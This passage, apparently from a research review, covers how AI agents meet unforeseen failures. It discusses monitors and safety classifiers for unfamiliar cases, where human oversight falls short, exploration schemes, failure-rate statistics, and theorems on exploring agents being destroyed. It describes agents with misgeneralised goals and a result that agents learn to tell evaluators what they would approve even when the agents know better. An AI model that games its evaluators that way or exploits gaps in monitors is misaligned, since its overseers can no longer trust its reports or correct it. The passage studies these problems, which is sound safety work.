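If q is 1%, an agent that finds the coin in 50 steps has about a 39% chance of having asked for help, and one still running after 300 steps has about a 95% chance. Most of the help therefore goes to the levels where the agent is failing.

The other successful method asked the expert for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. In 2024, this method had done worse than asking at random. It may have improved because a single late request at the wall now brought in the expert for the rest of the level, so the expert could go back for the coin.

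Results elsewhere are mixed. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method came first in more than three. Asking for help at random again did surprisingly well, and simple measures of the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. For language models, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety classifier on seven kinds of failure it had not been trained on. The classifier caught 39% of them. Adding two detectors of unfamiliar text raised this to 45%, a larger gain than using a classifier 20 times the size.

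A monitor can also look for failure directly, whether or not the case is familiar. The detector in *Just Ask Jev* (2026) uses one general question about failure. Its median score across 31 benchmarks was 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the eight benchmarks with validated labels, the score was 0.872.

### Waiting for an alarm

These results count against any plan in which a deployed agent acts as usual until something is flagged as unfamiliar. In CoinRun, the alarm tended to come after the mistake, and an agent with the wrong goal has no reason to represent a change like a moved coin. This is a reason to schedule some trials and requests for help in advance, as forced exploration does. Other algorithms search for cases where a system is confident and wrong.

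Random requests can come too late. Plaut points out that the fixed-probability rule works in CoinRun only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent at step 50, and the agent had a 1% chance (q) of asking at each step, about 60% of the agents heading for the wall would die before asking. A detector that fires at the wall would also be too late to help.

### Someone has to recognise the harm

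The coffee robot's reward leaves out the vase, just as the purchasing agent's payoff left out the staff addresses. If the robot breaks the vase while making good coffee, its log records a success, and nobody learns from the damage. If the robot updates its own policy, the result is worse, because the full reward reinforces the movement that broke the vase.

A correct signal is useful only if it leads to action. The AI company DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe that its reward was negative.

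An independent signal is evidence of harm that comes from outside the agent's reward and its own reports. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and shows no wind. If the developers check its answers against the same gauge, they will mark "no wind" as correct during a storm. Checking against a working gauge at a second station would reveal the error. Training feedback can't directly reflect anything the evaluators don't observe.

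Human reviewers can recognise harms that nobody wrote into the reward, such as the broken vase. But Plaut argues that people can't constantly supervise a growing number of agents and may respond too slowly to check each action, while an AI supervisor may misgeneralise too. Reviewers also miss what they can't judge, such as a subtle flaw in a program. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, a fully capable agent will give the answers the evaluator would approve, even where the agent has better information. An agent may learn to do this even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.

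An audit compares the agent's records with something outside them, such as the invoices with the boxes in the stockroom. Because audits happen after the event, they work for losses that build up slowly but can't prevent an order that bankrupts the office in a week. They also miss harms that leave no trace in the records. For example, the invoices don't show that supplier B sells addresses, though the office could include an invented employee in its orders to B and watch for junk mail in that name.

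Physical sensors work continuously, but they measure only what somebody thought to measure. A scale under the coffee machine doesn't register a broken vase. A camera may record it, but a person or a program still has to look at the picture and judge whether something went wrong. A sensor that also feeds the agent's reward isn't an independent check on the agent, because a single fault corrupts both the reward and the check.

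### Failures that new situations do not explain

Plaut doesn't attribute every failure after release to distribution shift. Some faults also occurred in training, where developers either saw and accepted them or missed them because they were rare or testing was inadequate. More trials can uncover rare faults, but they add little for faults developers already know about. Plaut also regards the technical problems behind privacy concerns as largely unrelated to distribution shift.

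Agents that are each safe alone can also cause harm together. Suppose 500 offices use copies of the same purchasing agent, and every copy places a small trial order with supplier B in the same week. Each order is sensible, but together they empty B's warehouse, and a hospital that depends on B gets no paper. Testing one copy at a time would never reveal this, so someone would have to look at all 500 orders together.

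## How can exploration be aimed at failures nobody has listed, and how much is enough?

Forced exploration in bandit algorithms typically gives every option an equal share of the trials. That is practical with two suppliers, but the result of an order also depends on what the agent buys, how much of it and how it pays. With 20 suppliers, 50 products, five payment methods and four order sizes, there are 20,000 combinations. If the agent has only one fault, which is that it pays twice when it buys a large batch of printers from supplier B by bank transfer, each random trial has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting that combination. The office would need about 60,000 trial orders for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

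Choosing trials at random is wasteful because it ignores earlier results. Faults are often related, so an agent that pays twice for printers may do the same with every bank transfer, but a random rule doesn't try more transfers after the first double payment. The advantage of random choice is that it needs no assumptions about where the faults are. Any way of aiming the trials requires some such assumption, so it gives up part of this advantage.

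### Spending checks where errors turn up

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* set out an early method for using results to aim the search. It was written for classifiers, programs that give each case a label, such as "cat" or "dog", and a confidence score. The method needs no access to the classifier's training data or inner workings. It does need somebody who can supply the right label for a case, and a budget for the number of such checks. It works in five steps:

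1. Choose a label that is costly when wrong, and collect every case that received this label with high confidence (above 0.65 in the experiments).
2. Sort these cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, and give each group a short description.
3. Check one case from each group.
4. For each later check, pick a group with a version of UCB that treats each group as one option, and check a random case from it.
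5. Stop when the budget runs out.

The payoff, or score, for checking a case x is

u(x) = 1[the label is wrong] − γ · cost(x).

The first term is 1 if the classifier made an error and 0 if it didn't. The cost of a check lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets its weight. The objective is to maximize the total score over the whole budget. With γ at 0.2, as in the experiments, and a cost of 1, a check that finds an error scores 0.8 and one that finds nothing scores −0.2.

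A group runs out of cases, unlike a slot machine, and checking cases changes the share of errors among those that remain. The method therefore weights each old result by the number of cases left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result came in. A result that came in when 40 cases were left has a weight of one quarter once only 10 are left.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on images of black dogs and of cats that were not black, then searched for errors among the images it confidently labeled "cat". The method often checked a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, where the errors were, and spent fewer checks on white cats. It had lower regret than checking cases at random or starting with the least confident labels. It also did better than checking the cases least similar to the training data, even though it doesn't need that data.

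The search works only if errors cluster and the recorded features distinguish the clusters. If errors are scattered at random, no algorithm can do better than blind search. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the clusters themselves by removing whole subgroups from the training data. The fourth was a more natural test, in which they applied a classifier trained on electronics reviews to book reviews. In that test, an existing bandit algorithm did slightly better than the new one on the same groups.

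The score also counts individual errors rather than failure modes. A hundred mislabelled white dogs are one failure mode, and an engineer who has seen five of them learns little from the other 95. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* suggests an extension that lowers the value of a type of error once the engineers know about it. Without that change, the method tends to keep finding more examples of the first large failure it discovers.

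An office could apply the method to its purchasing agent by grouping past orders by supplier, product, payment method and confidence, and having a person compare a few from each group with the deliveries. But a classifier's cases already exist, and checking them has no side effects. If the agent never buys from supplier B, there are no orders from B to check, so somebody has to place one. The formula isn't suited to such trial orders because it caps both γ and the cost at 1, so a check that finds an error never scores below zero, however much damage the order did.

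### Looking for what would change the agent's beliefs

An agent can also choose the trial from which it expects to learn the most. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe such an agent, called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers many possible environments and gives each a probability of being the real one. Let w(ν) be the probability of environment ν before a trial, and w(ν|h) its probability after the trial has had result h. The information gain from that result is

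IG(h) = Σ w(ν|h) · log( w(ν|h) / w(ν) ),

where the sum runs over all the environments. The gain is zero if the result leaves the probabilities as they were, and it grows as they shift. Before the trial, the agent doesn't know the result, so it averages over the possibilities. The expected information gain of a plan α is

V(α) = Σ P(h|α) · IG(h),

where the sum runs over all possible results. In words, the agent multiplies the probability of each result by the amount that result would change its beliefs, and adds up the products.

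Expected information gain is a poor guide to unknown unknowns because it is low whenever the agent is confident, even if the agent is wrong. Suppose one order would settle whether supplier B is reliable. If the agent considers both answers equally likely, the expected gain is 1 bit. If the agent is 99% sure that B is unreliable, the expected gain falls to 0.08 bits. Discovering that B is reliable would then change the agent's beliefs by 6.6 bits, but the agent sees only a 1% chance of that.

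The probability that Inq takes the next step of an exploratory plan is proportional to how much it expects to learn from the plan, up to a cap of 1/2 for a one-step plan, 1/12 for two steps and 1/36 for three. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's performance eventually approaches the best possible in any environment that a computer program could simulate, as long as there is a limit to how far ahead it plans. They assume that Inq gave the real environment a nonzero probability at the start. They also show that Inq's exploration fades to zero, because it has only a finite amount to learn.

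One advantage of expected information gain over surprise is that it falls when there is little left to learn. If B's delivery times vary randomly, the expected gain from another delivery is close to zero once the agent knows the odds, even though each delivery time is still a surprise. But the formula doesn't distinguish important knowledge from trivia. A supplier's website may have 40 unlabelled buttons, of which 39 open catalogue pages and one deletes the office's account. If the agent is equally unsure about all of them, each click has the same expected gain, because the formula has no term for damage.

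A designer could add such a term by multiplying the chance of finding a fault by the harm it would do if nobody found it. But someone would then have to describe that harm in advance, which for the coffee robot means thinking of the vases its designers overlooked.

### Language models that learn to explore first

Training a language model only to complete tasks can make it a worse explorer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to find out how each of three simulated text worlds worked, with no other task. They measured coverage, the share of places, objects and possible actions that an agent discovered. A program compiled the full list from the simulator's internal records. The small model Qwen3-4B averaged 28.5% coverage before training on tasks and 18.8% after. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, covered 89.5%.

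Ye and colleagues then trained small models on five attempts at a task for every attempt at pure exploration, and rewarded the exploration attempts for coverage. In one simulated bedroom, a model trained only on tasks stopped after one step. A model trained on both spent 49 steps opening drawers and picking things up, and covered 87% of the list. It learned, for example, that it could hold only one object at a time.

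The agent can use this knowledge later. In a scheme called Explore-then-Act, it first explores without a task, writes a summary and then receives the task along with the summary. The average success rates of Qwen3-4B across the three worlds were:

| Training | Task only | Exploration first, then task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the mixed training, which helped even when the agent went straight to the task. The exploration phase added another 2.3 points for the model with mixed training but nothing for the model trained only on tasks. With a budget of ten steps, notes from either model made a second agent do worse than with no notes.

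To test robustness, Ye and colleagues altered one of the worlds, a simulated household called ALFWorld. In one version they moved objects, for example from a kitchen counter to a bedroom drawer. In another they changed the rules for using objects, for example by closing a container that had always been open. In the third they added objects that resembled the right one. Success fell sharply for the model trained only on tasks. When the model with mixed training explored first, it had the highest success rate and the smallest drop.

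In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) trained agents to explore during a task only when they needed to. Simply telling an agent to try things out was often harmful. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in phone apps, this instruction lowered the success rate in eight of 12 combinations of model and training method.

Their own training begins with undoing. The model first learns to return from a screen to the previous one, because otherwise a useful look around can end in a failed task and count against exploring. In the second stage, a reward model estimates how much the agent's notes help it to finish the task. If m stands for the notes and s′ for the screen the agent has just visited, the exploration reward is roughly

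R = max{ q(m), γ² · q(m + s′) },

where q is the estimated usefulness. The factor γ is 0.9 and appears twice because looking and coming back take two steps. A look therefore pays only if it makes the notes at least 23% more useful.

The largest model trained this way, with 8 billion parameters, completed 82% of the AndroidWorld tasks, while the best of four other training methods reached 62% with a model of the same size. Without the exploration reward, the success rate fell to 63%. The skill also carried over to desktop computers. The model trained on phone apps completed 60.6% of the tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, compared with 64.3% for a model trained directly on OSWorld.

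Both studies show that exploration helps an agent cope with changes that get in the way of its task, such as a mug missing from the counter. Neither study counted the faults that exploration revealed, and Hua and colleagues' method gives an agent no reason to test a backup supplier or notice a broken vase, since neither affects whether it finishes the task. Coverage is more promising for finding unlisted failures because it needs only a list of places and actions, and nobody has to foresee what could go wrong with them. But no program can list everything in a real office, and full coverage would include destructive actions such as deleting the account. The undo step is another limit, because an agent can press the back button on a phone but may not be able to reverse a prepaid order.

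### Who should choose the trials?

Inq chooses trials based on its own beliefs, and the agents of Hua and colleagues choose trials that would help them finish their task. This saves trials when the beliefs and the objective are sound. But a faulty objective, as in goal misgeneralisation, can also distort the choice of trials. A purchasing agent whose goal is to order from supplier A has no use for other suppliers' prices. It may explore A's whole catalogue and never create an order where A is more expensive, which is the one situation that would reveal its goal.

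Let a(x) be the probability that the agent picks case x for a trial, and r(x) the probability that the trial then reveals the fault. The chance of finding the fault in one trial is

Σ a(x) · r(x),

summed over all cases. If a(x) is zero in every case where r(x) is above zero, the sum is zero, and a million trials reveal no more than ten. The agent need not be hiding anything for this to happen. A belief can have the same effect, because an environment that starts with probability zero keeps it whatever the agent observes, and the agent never expects to learn anything about it.

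If something outside the agent chooses some of the trials, combinations the agent would never choose can still be tried. Suppose 10% of trials use a combination picked at random from the office's 20,000. Each combination then comes up at least once every 200,000 trials on average. That is too rare to be much use by itself, but people can choose better than a random rule because they know things the agent doesn't. For example, the office manager knows the office wants low prices and can pick products for which A charges more.

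People have blind spots too, and a manager who shares the agent's low opinion of B won't choose B either. This is a reason to choose some trials at random even when people choose most of the others. The agent's own suggestions are still useful for finding faults unrelated to its objective, such as a misread delivery date, because it has seen more ordering pages than anyone in the office.

### How many trials are enough?

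Suppose each trial shows a certain failure with probability p, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials to find, and one that occurs once in a million takes about three million.

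Now suppose that ordinary behaviour triggers a fault once in 1,000,000 tasks and exploratory behaviour triggers it once in 1,000. If 1% of tasks are exploratory, the chance per task is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001099,

and the number of tasks needed falls from about 3,000,000 to about 273,000. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Share of exploratory tasks | All tasks needed | Exploratory tasks among them |
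|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,500,000 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 273,000 | 2,730 |
| 10% | 29,700 | 2,970 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Once exploration makes up at least 1% of tasks, the number of exploratory tasks needed to find the fault hardly changes, so a larger share mainly means finding it sooner. An office that handles 1,000 tasks a day would need about nine months at 1% and one month at 10%. Exploration saves time only if it is aimed well enough to trigger the fault more often than ordinary tasks do. Otherwise, the office still needs three million tasks and has spent resources on exploring as well.

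Real trials usually reveal less than the formula assumes. Ten identical orders to B on the same afternoon reveal little more than one. Reviewers also have to recognise the failure, so if they notice only one occurrence in four, the office needs four times as many trials.

By the same formula, a team that sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles on their own from 2009 to 2015,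 less than 0.5% of the distance needed.

A perfect record is the case that needs the fewest miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even further to reach the same precision, because deaths would be rarer.

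In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that this reasoning assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A software update can make miles driven before it poor evidence about the updated car. The same applies to a purchasing agent that rewrites its own instructions every week. An agent with a frozen policy stays the same, though the way people use it may still change.

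### Forecasting a failure before it happens

For some failures, a team can avoid the long wait. A language model usually picks its answers at random, with some more likely than others, so a question that received a safe answer may still have had a small chance of a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures that chance, either from the model's output probabilities or by asking the same question many times. It then uses the ten highest chances in a small test to estimate the highest chance in a much larger set of questions.

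Let Q(n) be the chance of producing the bad answer that only one question in n exceeds. The researchers found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if it is 8 for one question in 100 and 4 for one in 1,000, it should be about 2 for one in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous question in 100 would then produce the bad answer about 0.03% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 37% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions could easily pass without a bad answer, even though its results already point to serious trouble at 100,000.

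In tests of whether models would explain how to make dangerous substances, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write the test questions. They picked the better model 63% of the time, and 79% when the difference was large.

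A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true rate behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The study extrapolated to sets of questions up to a thousand times larger, but it always drew the small and large sets from the same source, so it did not examine what happens when users begin to ask different things. The method also needs a definition of the bad behaviour before it can measure anything, so it can't reveal new kinds of failure.

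### The chance of a failure nobody has seen

Finding all of an agent's faults takes more trials than finding one. If an agent has 100 faults, each with probability p of appearing in a trial, 3/p trials will reveal about 95 of them. Seeing all 100 with 95% confidence takes about 7.6/p trials. Teams don't know how many faults their agent has, so they can't use this calculation to decide when to stop.

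The Good–Turing estimate avoids the problem. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next trial will show a kind of failure that no earlier trial has shown:

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trials).

If an office has run 10,000 trials and seven kinds of failure have turned up exactly once, the estimated chance that the next trial will show a new kind is 7/10,000, or 0.07%. This works because any of the 10,000 trials could equally well have come last, and only the seven with a one-time failure would then have shown a kind not seen in the other 9,999. Kinds that have turned up many times don't enter the formula because they don't help estimate what remains hidden.

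At 0.07%, the office can expect a new kind of failure about once in 1,400 trials for now. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a new kind could do. The count of seven is also small enough that chance could have made it four or eleven. The count depends on how people sort the failures, too. Seven unusual late deliveries are seven new kinds if a reviewer separates them by cause, but none if the reviewer files them all under "late". A count of zero would give an estimate of zero, but there could still be new kinds left to find.

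The estimate applies only to trials like those already run. If 1% of the 10,000 trials were exploratory, it applies to future trials with the same mixture and is a poor guide to ordinary work alone. It becomes even less reliable when the world changes. Suppose B redesigns its ordering page overnight and every order to B now goes to an old address. The next morning the estimate is still 0.07%, but the next order to B is certain to show a new kind of failure.

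The office can limit the damage by counting only recent trials, as sliding-window UCB does when it drops old results. If it counts only the last 1,000 trials, one one-time failure gives an estimate of 0.1% and two give 0.2%, so the estimate is more current but much rougher. If the office knows when the change happened, it can start a new count from that day. Even then, it can't use a recent count to predict a redesign that B has not yet made.

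The formula gives a late parcel and an emptied bank account the same weight, and it counts a failure only after it has happened. In 3/p trials, a failure with probability p happens three times on average, unless someone fixes the fault after the first. Better-aimed exploration makes the first failure happen sooner and lets people test for it on a small order. If the office pays twice for one box of paper, it can get the money back and then check larger orders for the same fault.

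## Does enough exploration to find every failure end in disaster?

An office can recover from a double payment but not from bankruptcy. Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents hold only where no failure is permanent.

### The assumption that agents can always recover

The usual assumption is that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any situation to any other by choosing suitable actions. A warehouse robot that takes a wrong turn can drive back, but a trading agent that has gone bankrupt can't recover by placing more orders.

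Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, discuss a related sense of the word, in which a stream of rewards is ergodic if one agent's average over a very long time equals the average over many agents at a single moment. In their non-ergodic example, a delivery robot earns 90 points for a trip through a crowd and 80 for a longer trip around it, but each trip through the crowd carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A single trip through the crowd still earns more on average, about 89 points, but a robot that always goes that way makes only 99 successful trips on average before someone destroys it. Over 23 trips or more, the route around the crowd has the higher average total.

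Liaw and Plaut (2025) write in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory about sequences of decisions assumes agents can recover from every error. In bandit problems, this assumption holds if the loss from any single step is limited. Where actions change the agent's situation, theorists usually assume either that the environment resets regularly or that every situation is reachable from every other. Under these conditions, an agent can ignore risk and try every behaviour, because it can always make up for bad results later. Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once, but Liaw and Plaut show that when losses have no limit, one such try can have an infinite expected loss.

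If agents can't recover from mistakes, every agent can fail even on a tiny problem. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a choice between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a reward of 0, and nothing indicates which is which. The problem has two versions, depending on which action is the good one. Whatever rule the agent uses, in one of them it loses at least half a point per step on average, for as long as it runs.

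*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) proves that continual learning is compatible with both ergodic and non-ergodic environments, so a designer cannot infer from an agent's continued learning that its environment is ergodic.

### Either it happens or it becomes inaccessible

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies what happens to a thorough explorer without the ergodicity assumption. Its theorem uses three definitions.

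An environment is computable if a program can calculate, to any desired accuracy, the probability of each observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Computable environments can change over time, hide information and never reset. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) chose this class because it contains the real world if physics is computable.

Lattimore and Hutter also introduced asymptotic optimality, which means performing as well as possible in the long run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value V(h) is a weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect after history h, and V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could reach from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

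V*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows. Under the weak version, only the average of this gap over time has to shrink to zero. The agent may then go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

A bankrupt agent counts as optimal because the comparison starts from its present position, where no policy could do better. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this oddity as one reason why researchers usually assume ergodicity. Starting the comparison there also makes asymptotic optimality a much more modest goal than low regret, which compares the agent with a policy that chose well from the start. Some agents meet even the strong version of asymptotic optimality, including Inq, the information-seeking agent of Cohen and colleagues.

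Under the No Heaven assumption, no course of action in the agent's real environment has a value that approaches 1, which would mean nearly perfect rewards forever. The agent may still receive the top reward repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time ends up with the same outcome even without this assumption.

They prove that if the No Heaven assumption holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if some plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, has at least a fixed chance ε of causing it, and the opportunity for that plan keeps coming back in a form that a program could recognise. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, covering only opportunities that keep occurring in a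 lasting share of all steps.

### Why the agent has to try everything

The main step in the proof is the Try Everything lemma, which shows that the agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose, on the contrary, that the purchasing agent prepays supplier B five times and never does so again, although it always has the chance.

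1. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth prepayment, after which every reward is 1 forever. This environment is computable too, because its program only has to imitate the real environment and count prepayments.
2. The agent never makes a sixth prepayment, so it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
3. In the imagined environment, a sixth prepayment is always available and has a value of 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven assumption.
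4. The gap between the two values therefore never closes, and the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in the imagined environment.

This contradicts the premise that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so the agent has to prepay B a sixth time. The same reasoning applies to every later time. An agent that gives up on a behaviour ignores the possibility that trying it once more would bring lasting benefits.

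The result extends by induction to plans with several steps. If the agent carries out the first step of a two-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from completing the plan, so the argument about prepayments applies to the last step.

The theorem follows quickly. If a plan causes a disaster with a chance of at least ε each time, the chance of escaping it through n separate tries is at most

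(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which shrinks to zero as n grows.

The paper's title comes from the case in which the event is the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, since the theorem covers any event. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They call the agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way of destroying itself, and losing every such way means losing a great deal of ability. For example, an autopilot with no means of crashing the plane has probably lost control of it. They make an exception for chess programs, which are capable even though they can't destroy themselves.

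### Every failure that remains reachable

Cohen and colleagues write about earning rewards, so applying their proof to finding faults is an inference. Suppose a method of exploration is guaranteed to find every failure an agent can produce, in any computable environment. If the method stops prepaying B after five tries, it misses a fault that first appears on the sixth, so it has to keep trying everything. The rest of the proof then applies without any assumption about rewards. Exploration that is guaranteed to find every failure must therefore cause every failure that remains reachable, including those the office can't survive.

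Even the simplest forced exploration has this property, though it does not guarantee optimality. Suppose the purchasing agent picks 5% of its orders at random from the office's 20,000 combinations. Each combination then comes up at random about once in 400,000 orders. If only one combination would empty the bank account, an office that places 1,000 orders a day can expect to place that order about once in 400 days. Random choice would almost never cause a disaster that requires three particular orders in a row, since that sequence would come up about once in 64 quadrillion orders.

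Restricting the random orders to harmless combinations removes the danger, but the agent is then no longer guaranteed to find every failure, because it learns nothing about faults that appear only in the excluded combinations.

### The Bayesian agent that stops

An agent can also limit its exploration to actions whose benefits outweigh their downsides. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about its environment a probability, updates the probabilities as it gets evidence, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses.

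Cohen and colleagues work through an example with two actions, which are like choosing supplier A or supplier B. A always gives a reward of 0.5. B gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% probability that B will never improve and a 25% probability that B is good from the beginning. It spreads the remaining 25% over the later steps at which B could become good, giving each step less than the one before. Rewards count 10% less with every step of delay.

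Ordering only from A has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries B at the first step and returns to A in case of failure, the value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5875,

so the try is worthwhile. The factor 0.9 × 0.5 is what remains after one step without income.

Now suppose the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every hypothesis in which B has improved by then, and the probability that B will never improve rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most

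102/103 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore stops trying B for good.

Given its beliefs, the agent is prudent not to try B again, because another try would be worthwhile only if the chance that B had already improved were above 1/11, or about 9%. But if B does improve at step 150, the agent will never find out, and from then on it will earn 0.5 per step when it could have earned 1.

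Whether the agent stops depends on how it expects the world to change. In the example, B becomes less likely to improve the longer it goes without improving. If the agent instead gave B a constant 1% chance of improving at each step, then ten steps after a failed try it would put the chance that B had improved at 9.6%, and another try would be better than giving up.

Bad initial beliefs can stop an agent from exploring at all. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical model of a Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI nearly certain that any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns some reward, AIXI sticks to it. AIXI never corrects this belief, because it would have to depart from the policy to get evidence against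 it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that additional exploration can fix AIXI's failure to become asymptotically optimal. One way to add exploration is Thompson sampling, in which the agent now and then picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Cohen and colleagues list the Thompson sampling agent among those that, according to their result, will be destroyed or incapacitated.

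### How much of this applies to real agents

The proof depends on a demanding guarantee that the agent will do well even in the strange environment where a sixth prepayment brings perfect rewards forever. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow and can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that under more realistic uncertainties, an agent must still either give up knowledge or risk destruction.

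An agent with narrower hypotheses can stop exploring sooner. If the office knows that a dishonest supplier always cheats on the first order, one small order is enough to test a supplier. But the agent may then miss failures that its hypotheses leave out, which are the ones the office is looking for.

The lifetime contracts show that narrow hypotheses don't always remove the dilemma either. Liaw and Plaut prove a similar result for an agent that can act or abstain, where abstaining always earns 0. Every case the agent meets is far from anything it knows. Acting may earn 1 each time, or it may cause a loss proportional to the length of the run, and abstaining doesn't reveal which. The agent can't safely find out, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per step will shrink to zero.

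A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies to an agent that runs forever and does not specify how soon disaster comes. The agent never stops trying dangerous plans, but its tries can become extremely rare. Suppose it tries a dangerous plan with probability 1/t at step t. It then makes about seven tries in the first 1,000 steps and 14 in the first million. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, the overall chance of disaster reaches 95% after about 3,000 tries. Making that many tries would take a number of steps with about 1,300 digits.

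The promised success is also guaranteed only in the limit. Leike points out in his thesis that an agent can be arbitrarily lazy for any finite time and still be asymptotically optimal. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) add that finite-time guarantees are probably impossible in such general environments without further assumptions.

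For an agent that the office will retire after five years, the risk depends on the number of risky tries and the danger of each. A hundred tries, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin, add up to a 0.1% chance. If 10,000 offices run copies of the agent and each copy makes a hundred tries, the total is a million, and at least one office is almost certain to be ruined.

Incapacitation can also be harmless, or even intended. If the bank refuses any payment above a small daily limit, the agent can no longer empty the account in one afternoon, but it can still buy paper. Under the theorem, this limit counts as incapacitation just as a crippling loss of ability does, because both make an event inaccessible. A designer can therefore choose some events to make inaccessible before exploration begins. But a spending limit guards against only one kind of disaster, and the agent could still send the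 staff's addresses to a fraudster.

### A result that surprised few people

Cohen introduced the theorem on LessWrong as "nothing too surprising". Leike and colleagues had written in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain hidden treasure. In his thesis that year, Leike wrote, in wording suggested by Toby Ord, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. The 2020 paper added a precise theorem covering any event, with a proof.

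Cohen and colleagues argued that algorithms designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in real ones, because the assumption of ergodicity excludes catastrophe. By contrast, algorithms designed for an idealised kind of noise often do only slightly worse with real noise. They concluded that researchers need more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a broken arm is possible but a broken neck is not, until the child knows which dangers to avoid. The paper's own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor.

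Readers on LessWrong asked why the lesson wasn't to build Bayesian agents, which can decide that an exploratory action isn't worth the risk. Cohen answered that a Bayesian agent's balance between learning and safety depends entirely on its initial beliefs, so nobody can guarantee that the balance will be right. In his view, exploration isn't safe, and a person or some other trusted party should do it on the agent's behalf.

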